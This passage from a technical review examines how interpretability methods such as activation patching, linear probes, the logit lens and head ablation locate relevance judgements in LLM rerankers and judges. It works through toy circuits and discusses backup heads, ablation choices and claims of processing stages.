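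They then removed 16 features at a time. Removing features that appeared in both rankings changed 13 per cent of the answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for features that only the probe favoured and 1 per cent for random ones. When they ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. The features that only the probe favoured therefore do affect the answers, but the probe's weights are a poor guide to which features drive them.

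Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between probe and patching results in a 12-layer image model that counts shapes. The model makes its prediction from a summary token, much as Llama does from the last token. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary token with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching that token changed the prediction only in the final layers. Patching the shapes' tokens changed the predicted count in the middle layers, where probes read the count from them poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from those tokens, but patching them had no effect on the prediction.

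Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers is still writing new information into the summary token, which would weaken the effect of a patch there. The same could happen in a relevance judgement. For example, a probe might decode relevance at the last token in layer 12 while the model continues to draw information from the document and overwrites the patched value.

A test of causal use would change only what the relevance probe reads. An experimenter could take the last token's vector in the corrupted run and replace its component along the probe's direction with the one from the clean run:

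h(patched) = h(corrupted) + [w · (h(clean) − h(corrupted)) / (w · w)] w

If this restored the "yes" and an equal change in a random direction did not, the direction would causally influence the answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram have similar evidence for length. Removing a length direction from the judges' residual streams changed their length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 but did not change their agreement with human preferences.

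Even a successful swap would not prove that the model normally uses the direction, because a trained direction can activate a pathway that is normally inactive. The evidence would be stronger if the patched vectors stayed within the normal range and the effect disappeared when the experimenter blocked the later components that read the direction.

### The depths side by side

The table puts the results on a common scale. Where a study gives a layer number, the depth is that number plus one, divided by the total number of layers. The attention rankings described earlier come from Chen and colleagues.

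| Method and source | Model and task | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Patching MLP outputs at the document, Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise yes-or-no relevance | Largest effect at 0.03 (layer 0 of 32) |
| Patching attention outputs at the last token, Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, yes-or-no relevance | Largest effect at 0.50 (layer 15 of 32) |
| Patching the last token's residual stream, Mukherjee and Sitaram | 39 judges, better of two answers | Verdict first flips at 0.58 (median) |
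| Ranking by attention from the query, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, ranking 100 documents | Best layer at 0.59 (layer 18 of 32) |
| Ranking by attention from the query, Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, ranking 100 documents | Best layer at 0.53 in both |
| Probes at the last token, Bernardelle and colleagues | Six models, graded relevance | Best layers mostly between 0.50 and 1.00 |
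| Logit lens at the last token, Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, yes-or-no relevance | 95% of final accuracy before 0.60 |
| Lens at the last token, Mukherjee and Sitaram | 39 judges, better of two answers | First matches the verdict at 0.91 (median) |

Some of these figures are peaks and others are the first layer to pass a threshold, and the models, prompts and token positions also vary. But the depths could differ even in a single model on a single prompt. Take the crossed set from earlier, in which a passage gives the snowfall for New York or Boston and the query asks about one of the two cities. Let a be 1 if the passage is about New York and −1 if it is about Boston, and let b encode the query the same way. The passage is relevant when a × b = 1.

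Suppose that attention heads bring a and b to the last token in layer 15, an MLP computes their product in layer 20, and a later component converts the product into a "yes" or "no" in layer 28. The three methods then give these results at the last token:

| After layer | Patching the whole vector | Linear probe for relevance | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | No effect | Chance | Nothing |
| 15 | Restores the answer | Chance | Nothing |
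| 20 | Restores the answer | Perfect | Nothing |
| 28 | Restores the answer | Perfect | Reads the answer |

The probe fails in layer 15 because no weighted sum of a and b separates the relevant pairs from the irrelevant ones. If its score is w₁a + w₂b + c, the scores of the two relevant pairs add up to 2c, and so do those of the two irrelevant pairs. The probe would need the first total to be positive and the second negative. Patching still works in layer 15 because the later layers can multiply a and b. All three methods describe this model correctly, but they would place "relevance" in layers 15, 20 and 28.

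After layer 20, a probe could still read the passage's city from a with perfect accuracy, but changing a alone would no longer affect the answer. *MicroLens* (2026) reports a real case. The word "Texas" stayed just as readable at the last token after later processing had picked it up, but swapping it almost never changed the answer. The choice of lens also affects how early information can be read. On two-step questions, an alternative called the J-lens read the intermediate idea in layer 7, while the logit lens first read it in layer 22.

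### What last-token probes leave out

Bernardelle and colleagues probed only the last token of the prompt, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The model may already have compared the passage with the query in early layers, where decoding from that token is weak. Their prompt gives the query before the passage, so the comparison could, for example, begin at the passage's tokens in layer 5 and reach the last token only in layer 15. A last-token probe would not detect it before then. Patching at the passage's tokens can reveal such earlier steps, which is one reason it produces effects at depths where these probes are weak.

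The model may determine its grade after the last token of the prompt. The prompt that Bernardelle and colleagues used for MIRACL specifies an answer beginning with "##final score:", so at the last prompt token the model normally predicts the start of that phrase. It predicts the number a few tokens later and can attend to the passage again in the meantime. The probes therefore measure a judgement available before the answer begins, which may differ from the one the model writes. With the yes-or-no prompts of Liu and colleagues, the model predicts the answer directly at the last token.

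Fan and colleagues studied earlier positions without training a probe. They kept the second segment of the prompt fixed, changed the first, and measured how similar the second segment's vectors remained in each layer. The similarity stayed near 1 in the shallow layers, then fell sharply at the depth where the lens's accuracy rose. This shows at what depth information from the first segment enters the second, but not whether that information is a relevance judgement or just content.

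A probe at the passage's tokens could help separate the two. Passages vary in length, so the experimenter would have to average their vectors or choose one position, such as the final word. The experimenter should also run the same probe on a prompt with the passage first, where the causal mask prevents the passage's tokens from attending to the query. Any accuracy there must come from the passage alone, for example because relevant passages tend to be better written. Only the additional accuracy with the query first could reflect a comparison between the two texts.

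## Removing components to test whether they are needed

Ablation tests whether a model still answers correctly after losing a component. The experimenter runs the model on an ordinary prompt but replaces the component's output with something uninformative, then measures how much worse the model does. Liu and colleagues used it to check whether the heads they had found by patching matter when Llama labels and ranks documents.

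### What replaces a removed component

Every component adds a vector to the residual stream, so removing one means replacing its vector with another. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, *mean ablation* uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, and *resample ablation* uses its output from some other prompt. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), zero ablation sets the output to an arbitrary point, while mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts.

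The constant part of a head's output matters because later layers may depend on it. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 3 for a relevant document and by 2 for an irrelevant one. A second head adds 1 for the relevant document and subtracts 1 for the irrelevant one, and later layers always subtract 2.5. The table gives the result of replacing the first head's output.

| Value used for the first head | Relevant document | Irrelevant document |
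|---|---|---|
| Its own output | 3 + 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, "yes" | 2 − 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, "no" |
| Zero | 0 + 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, "no" | 0 − 1 − 2.5 = −3.5, "no" |
| The mean, 2.5 | 2.5 + 1 − 2.5 = 1, "yes" | 2.5 − 1 − 2.5 = −1, "no" |
| Its output for the other document | 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, "yes" | 3 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, "no" |

The second head can distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones without the first head, as shown by mean ablation, which replaces the first head's output with its average. Zero ablation, which replaces that output with zeros, makes the first head look indispensable because the model then judges every document irrelevant.

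Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. The component's own value is at 1, its value on the matching prompt with the opposite answer is at −1, and the midpoint between them is at 0:

dose = 2 · (midpoint − replacement) / (opposite value − own value)

For the relevant document in the example, zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 2.5/(2 − 3) = −5. Zero ablation therefore does far more than remove the head's signal, since even swapping in the other document's value gives a dose of only −1. Replacing a component with its mean over a whole dataset gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be large for a single pair if its two values are close together.

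Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that zero ablation changes the length of the final vector more than the other methods do. The model rescales this vector in the last step of the calculation, so the change in length strengthens or weakens every other component's contribution. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a reduced model had to keep more components to work when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their means.

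Liu and colleagues used mean ablation with a separate mean for each query. For yes-or-no judgements, they averaged a head's output over one positive and one negative example, which Ahmad and colleagues call the midpoint. An ablated head therefore adds the same vector for both documents. This suits a test of relevance because the head can no longer help to distinguish the documents but still supplies what it would have supplied for both, such as information about the query. For reranking, they averaged over all the candidates for a query.

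### The head-removal test

Liu and colleagues selected the 20 heads with the largest indirect effects at each of the four groups of positions. They ablated each set of 20 separately, then all four together. For comparison, they also ablated 80 randomly chosen heads, averaging the results over five draws. Eighty heads are 7.8 per cent of Llama's 1,024. The labelling test used 200 MS MARCO examples, half of them positive, and the reranking test used BM25's top 20 passages for the 2019 TREC queries.

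| Heads ablated | F1, pointwise | F1, pairwise | nDCG@10, pointwise | nDCG@10, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 80 random | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 20 document | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 query | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 20 instruction | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 20 last-token | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| All four sets | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

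Ablating random heads or the document heads had almost no effect. A change of 0.01 in F1 corresponds to about two of the 200 examples. Ablating the query heads had a somewhat larger effect. Ablating the instruction heads had its largest effect in pairwise labelling, where F1 fell by 0.18. Ablating the last-token heads caused most of the drop in every column, and ablating all four sets lowered F1 to the level of guessing and nDCG@10 to about BM25's 0.51.

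Liu and colleagues conclude that the heads are necessary for tasks involving relevance. The difference between the selected heads and the random ones is large enough to show that the selected heads matter, although the labelling examples apparently come from the same queries that Liu and colleagues used to select them. The heads also mattered on the TREC queries, which they had not used for selection.

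How much relevance information disappears is less clear. On a balanced test, random guessing scores an F1 of 0.50, but answering "yes" every time scores 0.67. Without the last-token heads, pointwise F1 is 0.55, which is worse than always answering "yes". A general shift towards "no" could cause part of that drop even if relevant documents still scored higher than irrelevant ones. The reranking results suggest that this happened to some extent. Pointwise reranking depends only on the order of the scores, and without the last-token heads it still reached 0.56, keeping nearly half of the model's gain over BM25. A better measure would be how often the relevant document gets a higher logit difference than the irrelevant one, since a uniform shift cannot affect that.

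Some information about relevance may remain even at the 0.51 measured after ablating all four sets. Purely random scores would shuffle the 20 candidates, and a shuffled list should do worse than BM25's order. Either the ablated model still contains some information about relevance, or the procedure left many candidates where BM25 had put them, which could happen if the model's answers produced many ties.

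### Relevance or any yes-or-no answer

Liu and colleagues attribute the large effect of the last-token heads to their position, which is directly related to the output. These heads, like L15H4 and L31H1, may therefore help with any yes-or-no question. Mean ablation cannot rule this out, because a head that merely passes on a "yes" from earlier layers also gives different outputs for the two documents, and replacing both outputs with their average erases that difference.

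Random heads are a weak control here because many of them may do little for any task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) added a stricter control, ablating the components selected for a different task. They tested five models of up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For most tasks, ablating the selected heads and MLPs did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and type. But ablating another task's components lowered accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with another. This shows that a set can do more damage than a random one without being specific to its task. Most of the shared components were MLPs, so the cross-task result may not carry over to a set made up only of heads.

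There is also some direct evidence that models use general-purpose components to reach such verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model that Liu and colleagues studied, whether factual statements were true or false. Replacing the value of one neuron in layer 18 with its value from the opposite statement removed 53 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. The neuron's output raises the scores of "true" and "yes" and lowers the score of "false". If the same neuron is active in relevance judgements, heads that feed into it would look like relevance heads in Liu and colleagues' test.

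A control experiment would ablate the same 20 heads while the model answers other questions about the same documents, such as "Does the document mention a city?" It would also keep the question about relevance but change the answer to a grade from 0 to 3. The possible outcomes are easy to tell apart:

| What the heads contribute to | Relevance, yes or no | City mentioned, yes or no | Relevance, grade 0 to 3 |
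|---|---|---|---|
| Judging relevance | Falls | Unchanged | Falls |
| Answering yes or no | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| Any judgement about a text | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The questions should be about equally hard for the intact model, because removing any component will reduce performance more on a question the model already answers with low confidence. The experimenter should recalculate the means for each question, using one document for which the correct answer is "yes" and one for which it is "no". Reusing the relevance means would leave the city question's signal at an arbitrary strength.

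### Backup behaviour

Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation for why removing the document and query heads has little effect. Other components may hold the same information, so losing a few heads does not disrupt the model. Researchers call this backup behaviour or self-repair.

A simple example has two attention heads. On a relevant document, head A adds 2 to the logit difference between "yes" and "no", and head B adds whatever is needed to bring the heads' total to 2. On an irrelevant document, both heads add 0. Later layers always subtract 1, so the answer for an irrelevant document is "no". Removing a head means setting its output to 0.

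| Removed | Output of A | Output of B | Logit difference | Answer to the relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 1 | "yes" |
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | "yes" |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | "yes" |
| Both | 0 | 0 | −1 | "no" |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer. Patching would find only A, because B's output is 0 in the clean run and copying it into a corrupted run restores nothing. Patching does worse here than in the OR circuit described earlier, where restoring either head brings back the answer. A list of heads chosen by indirect effect would include A but not B, so ablating the whole list would leave the answer intact.

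McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the top word's score lowered it less. For middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on general text in several families of models. They measured repair as the difference between a head's direct contribution to the right word's logit and the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. Some of it came just from the final rescaling, which tends to amplify the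 remaining components when one is missing.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured how much the backup heads contribute when GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. Ablating the three main name-copying heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

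Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backup components switch on in response to damage. In their true-or-false task, they varied the dose given to the most important neurons and measured how much 81 later components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of these supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the main signal weakened. These components follow the same rule in the undamaged model, so no damage-detection mechanism is needed. Head B in the example also works this way, since its output on a relevant document is always 2 minus A's.

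This account fits much of what Gong and colleagues found, including that the backups respond more strongly as more of the main heads are removed. Either way, ablating one component at a time understates what it does in the intact model.

It is unclear how much backup an 8-billion-parameter model has. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated name-copying heads in six Pythia models and compared the models at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only 0.12. However, McGrath and colleagues found 70 per cent recovery in a model close to Llama's size, though they ablated whole layers and used a different task.

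Liu and colleagues' table shows no sign that their four sets of heads back each other up. If they did, ablating all four together should lower performance by more than the sum of the separate losses. For pointwise F1, the separate losses are 0.01, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.36, which add up to 0.60, but the joint loss is only 0.44. The joint loss is also smaller than the sum in the other three columns. This isn't decisive, because scores near the level of guessing can't fall much further, some heads may belong to more than one set, and the backups may lie outside all four. Ablating only the document and query heads together would be more informative. If pointwise F1 fell by much more than 0.11, the sum of their separate losses, that would suggest that they compensate for each other.

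A simpler possible explanation for why removing the 20 document heads had little effect is that they were never an important route. Patching found the largest early effects in the MLPs at the document's tokens, and this test left every MLP in place. The document's words also stay in the residual stream even when the heads are removed.

### Necessity, sufficiency and minimality

A set of components is *necessary* if the model fails without it. It is *sufficient* if the model still succeeds with everything else ablated, and *minimal* if removing any member would then hurt performance. In the two-head example, A and B are necessary as a pair, though neither is on its own. A alone is sufficient, and a set containing only A is minimal. But an explanation based only on A would wrongly predict that removing A from the full model ruins the answer. The set is not *complete*, because a complete set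 responds to the removal of components as the full model does.

Liu and colleagues tested only whether whole sets of heads were necessary. They acknowledge that they cannot claim their components are sufficient or minimal, and they leave open whether a minimal circuit for relevance exists. The study of assistant roles also removed heads without testing whether the remaining ones were needed.

To test sufficiency, an experimenter could keep the 80 selected heads and replace the other 944 with their means. The choice of replacement matters much more in this test than when removing the selected heads, because it affects nearly all the heads. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an experiment with three replacement methods. When the circuit was removed, all three gave similar results, from 74 to 81 per cent on the paper's measure of necessity. When only the circuit was kept, the model made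 the same prediction as before in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values.

Testing whether all 80 heads are needed would take little compute. Restoring the normal output of one head at a time, on 200 prompts each, takes 16,000 runs. Many of the 80 are probably unnecessary, because the last-token heads alone account for 0.36 of the 0.44 lost in pointwise F1.

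### Searching for components that act together

To find combinations that individual effects miss, an experimenter cannot simply try every set, since there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 heads out of 1,024. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, replace the all-or-nothing choice with a dial m for each component, running from 0 to 1:

output = (1 − m) · normal output + m · output from the other prompt

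Because the dials are continuous, gradient descent can adjust all of them at once to make the joint effect as large as possible. A penalty discourages large numbers of open dials and intermediate settings:

penalty = λ₁ · Σ m + λ₂ · Σ m(1 − m)

The second term is zero when m is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5. The search starts with a small penalty and increases it until at most the desired number of dials remain above 0.5.

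On tests of gender bias, the gradient search usually found sets of heads with larger joint effects than picking the heads with the largest individual effects. In GPT-2 medium, it came close to a greedy search, which adds the best remaining head at each step, but ran 229 times faster. The results for Llama-3.2-1B show a risk in Liu and colleagues' method of selection. On one test, the joint effect of the individually strongest heads fell from 0.450 to 0.366 as the set grew from 10 to 40 per cent of all heads, so some of the added heads counteracted the others. The gradient search did worse at 10 per cent, with 0.366, but reached 2.449 at 40 per cent. It is not guaranteed to find the best set, and a search for the largest effect can also exploit unnatural combinations of values, so the chosen heads need testing on new prompts.

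For relevance, the search could look for the set of 20 heads whose mean ablation most reduces the gap between the logit differences of relevant and irrelevant documents. If this set was very different from the 20 last-token heads and ablating it did more damage on the TREC queries, the heads' individual effects would have been a poor guide to which heads matter as a group.

Gong and colleagues' method is better suited to testing the backup explanation. They ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with a known set already missing, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows:

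backup score = effect with the set missing − effect with the set present

In GPT-2 small, testing candidate heads with and without a known set of three heads ranked a known backup head above another candidate 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. In Llama, the known set would be the 20 document heads, leaving 1,004 candidates. Testing each candidate on 200 prompts, once with the document heads and once without them, would take about 400,000 runs, or 11 hours at ten runs a second. If other heads do compensate for the loss of the document heads, some candidates should matter much more after those 20 are removed, and ablating those candidates as well should finally lower F1.

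## Deciding whether the effects amount to stages

Liu and colleagues conclude that Llama judges relevance in three ranges of layers, which in turn extract information, apply the instruction and form the answer. For these ranges to be stages, each must do one kind of work, and later layers must depend on the result. A peak in the patching effects within each range is not enough to show this. Suppose three heads, in layers 5, 15 and 25, each compare the document with the query independently and add 1 to the logit difference. Patching would show three peaks at three depths, but the heads could swap layers without changing the answer.

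### What stages require beyond peaks

A claim of stages needs at least four things:

| Requirement | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Researchers fix the boundaries before the test | On new prompts, the effects change at other layers |
| Layers on each side of a boundary do different operations | Layers on both sides respond alike to changes in the document, query and instruction |
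| Later layers depend on earlier ones | Later layers work normally when they can't read what the earlier ones added |
| Individual prompts show the same order | Many prompts show the reverse order |

Fixing the boundaries before looking at the curves matters because two boundaries can divide 32 layers in 465 ways. Anyone who looks at the curves first can probably find a division that seems to fit.

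The requirement about operations is needed because effects in different places can come from the same kind of work. An effect at the document in layer 3 and another at the last token in layer 20 show that information has moved, but both layers might only be copying it. Testing whether one effect depends on another rules out cases like the three independent heads. Individual prompts need checking because most patching studies, including the one on relevance, report averages.

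### How averages hide a boundary

In a hypothetical example with four prompts, we patch the whole residual stream at the document's tokens after each layer. In every prompt, the effect falls from 1 to 0 in a single layer, once the necessary information has moved to later positions, but that layer differs from prompt to prompt.

| After layer | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D | Average |
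|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The average declines over eleven layers and suggests a gradual handover that happens in none of the prompts.

Averages can also show an order that many prompts don't follow. Suppose that in 60 of 100 prompts, the query positions have an effect of 1 in layer 10 and the instruction positions have an effect of 1 in layer 14. In the other 40, the instruction positions have that effect in layer 8 and the query positions have it in layer 12. The average query effect peaks at layer 10 and the average instruction effect at layer 14, both at 0.6, so the query appears to come first.

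Single prompts do vary this much in factual recall. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts one by one in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Two well-known methods for editing the facts a model has stored change layers in the range 4 to 9, chosen from average tracing effects. But many of the facts had their largest effects in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

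One remedy is to find each prompt's transition layer and align the curves at that layer before averaging them. The experimenter must find the layer with a separate measurement, because aligning noisy curves at their largest drop produces a sharp step in the average even if none of the curves has one.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* combines two measurements in this way, though it compares only their averages. The researchers used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the valid answers filled the top ranks for multiple-choice and sentiment questions. They then copied the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question, one layer at a time. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter from A to D when the copy was made at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was made at a late one. The switch came at about the depth where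 the valid answers had first filled the top ranks.

The paper concludes that the model first collects the valid options and then reasons about them. The agreement on the depth of the switch is good evidence of a transition, but activations copied from a late enough layer necessarily carry the answer from their original prompt. The switch may therefore only mark the point at which information about the options has finished moving from the rest of the prompt to the answer position.

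### Judges of summaries

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied two models trained to grade text from 1 to 5: Themis, built on Llama-3-8B, and Prometheus, built on Mistral-7B. Each judge read a news article and a summary of it. For the corrupted prompt, GPT-4o inserted a single error into the summary and recorded its position. Four types of error, such as misspellings and wrong tenses, affected readability, and four others, such as swapped names and numbers, affected accuracy. The clean and corrupted runs therefore differed far less than two runs with different documents do.

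Many of these errors barely changed the rating, so Vasava and Jiang dropped pairs whose expected rating moved by less than 0.05. This left about 25 to 40 per cent of the readability pairs and 50 to 70 per cent of the accuracy pairs. The results therefore describe how the judges process errors that change their ratings by at least that much.

At the changed word, the MLPs of layers 0 to 5 had the largest effects. In Themis, attention at the last token mattered almost only in layers 13 to 15. The MLP effects there rose in steps, at layers 17 to 18 and 25 to 27, and peaked in layer 31. In Prometheus, attention effects at the last token were more spread out, at layers 14 to 17, 19 to 21 and 29 to 30, and the last MLP had a negative effect on the clean rating. Under the logit lens, Themis gave almost no probability to any rating until about layer 22. For every type of error, the probability rose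 most steeply at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus.

Vasava and Jiang describe two stages. In the first, below layer 15, attention compares the summary with the article and sends the result to the last token. In the second, from layer 15 onwards, MLPs integrate that result and write the rating. The main number they give for the split is the average MLP effect at the last token of Themis, which was 0.010 below layer 15 and 0.151 from layer 15 onwards.

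They then repeated the experiment on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and kept the boundary at layer 15. The averages were 0.007 and 0.153 in Themis, and −0.003 and 0.088 in Prometheus. The ratings became readable at the same layers as before, and within one layer of the median in 89 to 100 per cent of samples, depending on the group. This experiment meets two of the requirements better than the relevance study does, because the boundary came from earlier data and the read-out depth holds for single prompts. The routing was less stable, since the attention peak in Prometheus moved to layer 16.

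The evidence for different operations is weaker. An MLP at the last token can't respond to an error in the summary until attention has brought information about the error to that token. If this happens mainly in layers 13 to 15, the last-token MLPs in lower layers will have almost no effect, whatever those layers do at other tokens. The contrast between 0.010 and 0.151 therefore adds little evidence beyond the routing result.

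Removing heads gives better evidence that some comparison happens in lower layers. In Themis, layers 10 and 11 contained 30 per cent of the heads whose removal noticeably changed the result, nearly five times what an even spread across layers would give. These heads may do this comparison at the summary's tokens before layers 13 to 15 pass the outcome on.

The read-out at layer 26 can also be interpreted in two ways. Probability rises on all five ratings together, so the model may be preparing to write a digit, as the format requires, rather than choosing a particular rating. Comparing the five rating scores only with each other at every layer would distinguish these possibilities.

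Vasava and Jiang also did not test whether the later MLPs depend on the routing. They could copy the corrupted attention outputs of layers 13 to 15 into the clean run at the last token and record the later MLPs' outputs. If those MLPs depend on the routing, their outputs should move most of the way to their values in the corrupted run.

### The judge before its training

Vasava and Jiang ran the same tests on Llama-3-8B without the training that turned it into Themis. The base model had the same attention band around layer 13, but the boundary at layer 15 was much less distinct.

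| At the last token | Llama-3-8B | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Average MLP effect below layer 15 | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| Average MLP effect from layer 15 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| Ratio | 2.3 | 15.6 |
| Rating becomes readable | Layer 28 | Layer 26 |

According to the paper's abstract, the base model doesn't reproduce the separation of stages, but the figures show a weak separation. The paper also reports that the later MLP effects are equally large in both models, but the 0.125 it gives for Themis is the average for swapped names alone. Over all errors, the effect from layer 15 onwards is about 15 per cent larger in Themis than in the base model. Neither correction changes the main contrast, the drop from 0.056 to 0.010 in the lower layers.

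This control matters for relevance judging because Liu and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of Llama-3-8B. In the base model, information already reaches the last token around layer 13, without any training as a judge. An attention peak at layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may therefore be where models of this family usually bring information to the last token, whatever the question. The clear separation seems to come from specialised training on ratings, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has not had. Prometheus has no matching control, so the effect of training might differ in Mistral.

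### What tuning changes in rerankers

Studies of fine-tuned rerankers approach the question through the weights. They mostly use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

W(tuned) = W + B · A

The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 1 means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

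Nijasure, Chowdhury and Allan (2025), in *How Relevance Emerges*, tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B on MS MARCO and tested them on the 2019 TREC queries. Rank-1 LoRA updates were enough, with Llama reaching an nDCG@10 of 0.751, compared with 0.738 at rank 32. The success of such small updates suggests that tuning mostly redirects abilities the model already has, which fits the base-model control for Themis.

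The location of the tuning update is poor evidence of where the model judges relevance, because it depends on which parts the experimenter allows to change. A tuned Llama scored 0.766 with its full update, 0.599 when only the attention updates were kept, 0.434 when only the MLP updates were kept, and 0.186 when both were removed. But a new version in which only the MLPs were trained scored 0.750, or 98 per cent of the full score. The MLPs had contributed less in the first version because attention was also free to change.

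In Llama, keeping only the MLP updates in layers 5 to 15 gave 0.668, compared with 0.750 for the full MLP-only version. In Pythia, keeping those 11 layers gave 0.590, and keeping the other 21 gave 0.402.

Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied attention in RankLLaMA, the reranker built on Llama 2. They kept the attention updates in one window of six layers and reset the others, or did the reverse. On 50 queries with 100 candidates each, tuning had raised nDCG from 0.199 to 0.911. Keeping a window within layers 10 to 18 recovered more than 0.4 of that 0.712 gain, and resetting windows in this region hurt performance most. Layer 29 also had a large effect on its own, which doesn't fit a single block of important layers in the middle. In a second version, tuned on whole documents, the most important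 layers were about 7 to 16.

All these models kept their tuned MLPs, which probably account for some of the recovered 0.4. That would explain why keeping almost any single attention layer gave a similar gain. The comparison between windows is still fair because the MLPs were the same in each.

The windows that helped most were also those where tuning had increased attention to rare words (rank correlation 0.92) and attention from the document to the query (0.71). Perlman and colleagues call their account correlational. The windows overlap, and two measures that both rise towards the middle of a network will correlate even if neither causes the other.

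### Four stages for any text

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known general account. They deleted single layers, or swapped two neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models reading ordinary text. Without retraining, the models still made 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and changing the last often did considerable harm, but deleting or swapping middle layers did little. The paper proposes four stages based on these results and other measurements, some of them on Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi models.

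| Proposed stage | Work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins pieces of words and names | Attention to nearby tokens; severe damage from changing the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning from context | Probes for word meaning do best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next words | From about the midpoint, the lens becomes more certain and neurons that promote particular words appear |
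| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress words multiply near the end |

The first row gives another possible explanation for the large effect of Llama's layer 0 MLP at the document's tokens. If almost any text prediction fails without the first layer, the effect may have nothing to do with relevance.

Swapping layers directly tests the boundaries between stages. Exchanging two layers within a stage should do little harm, but a swap across a boundary should do more because the later layer then runs before its input is ready. Lad and colleagues found harmful swaps mainly at the two ends of the network. Their boundary near the middle has less causal support because it rests on probes, the lens and counts of neurons. They describe the boundaries as approximate and note that one layer may contain several stages at once and that individual tokens may take different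 routes.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested dependence between layers, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. They skipped layer s and measured how much the contribution c of each later layer changed:

change in layer l = ‖c(l) − c(l, with s skipped)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers computed considerably more than skipping one in the second half did, although both affected the predicted word equally. The late layers therefore seem to depend on the output of the first half and barely on one another. This is evidence for one boundary near the middle, but against dividing the second half into further stages that each depend on the previous one.

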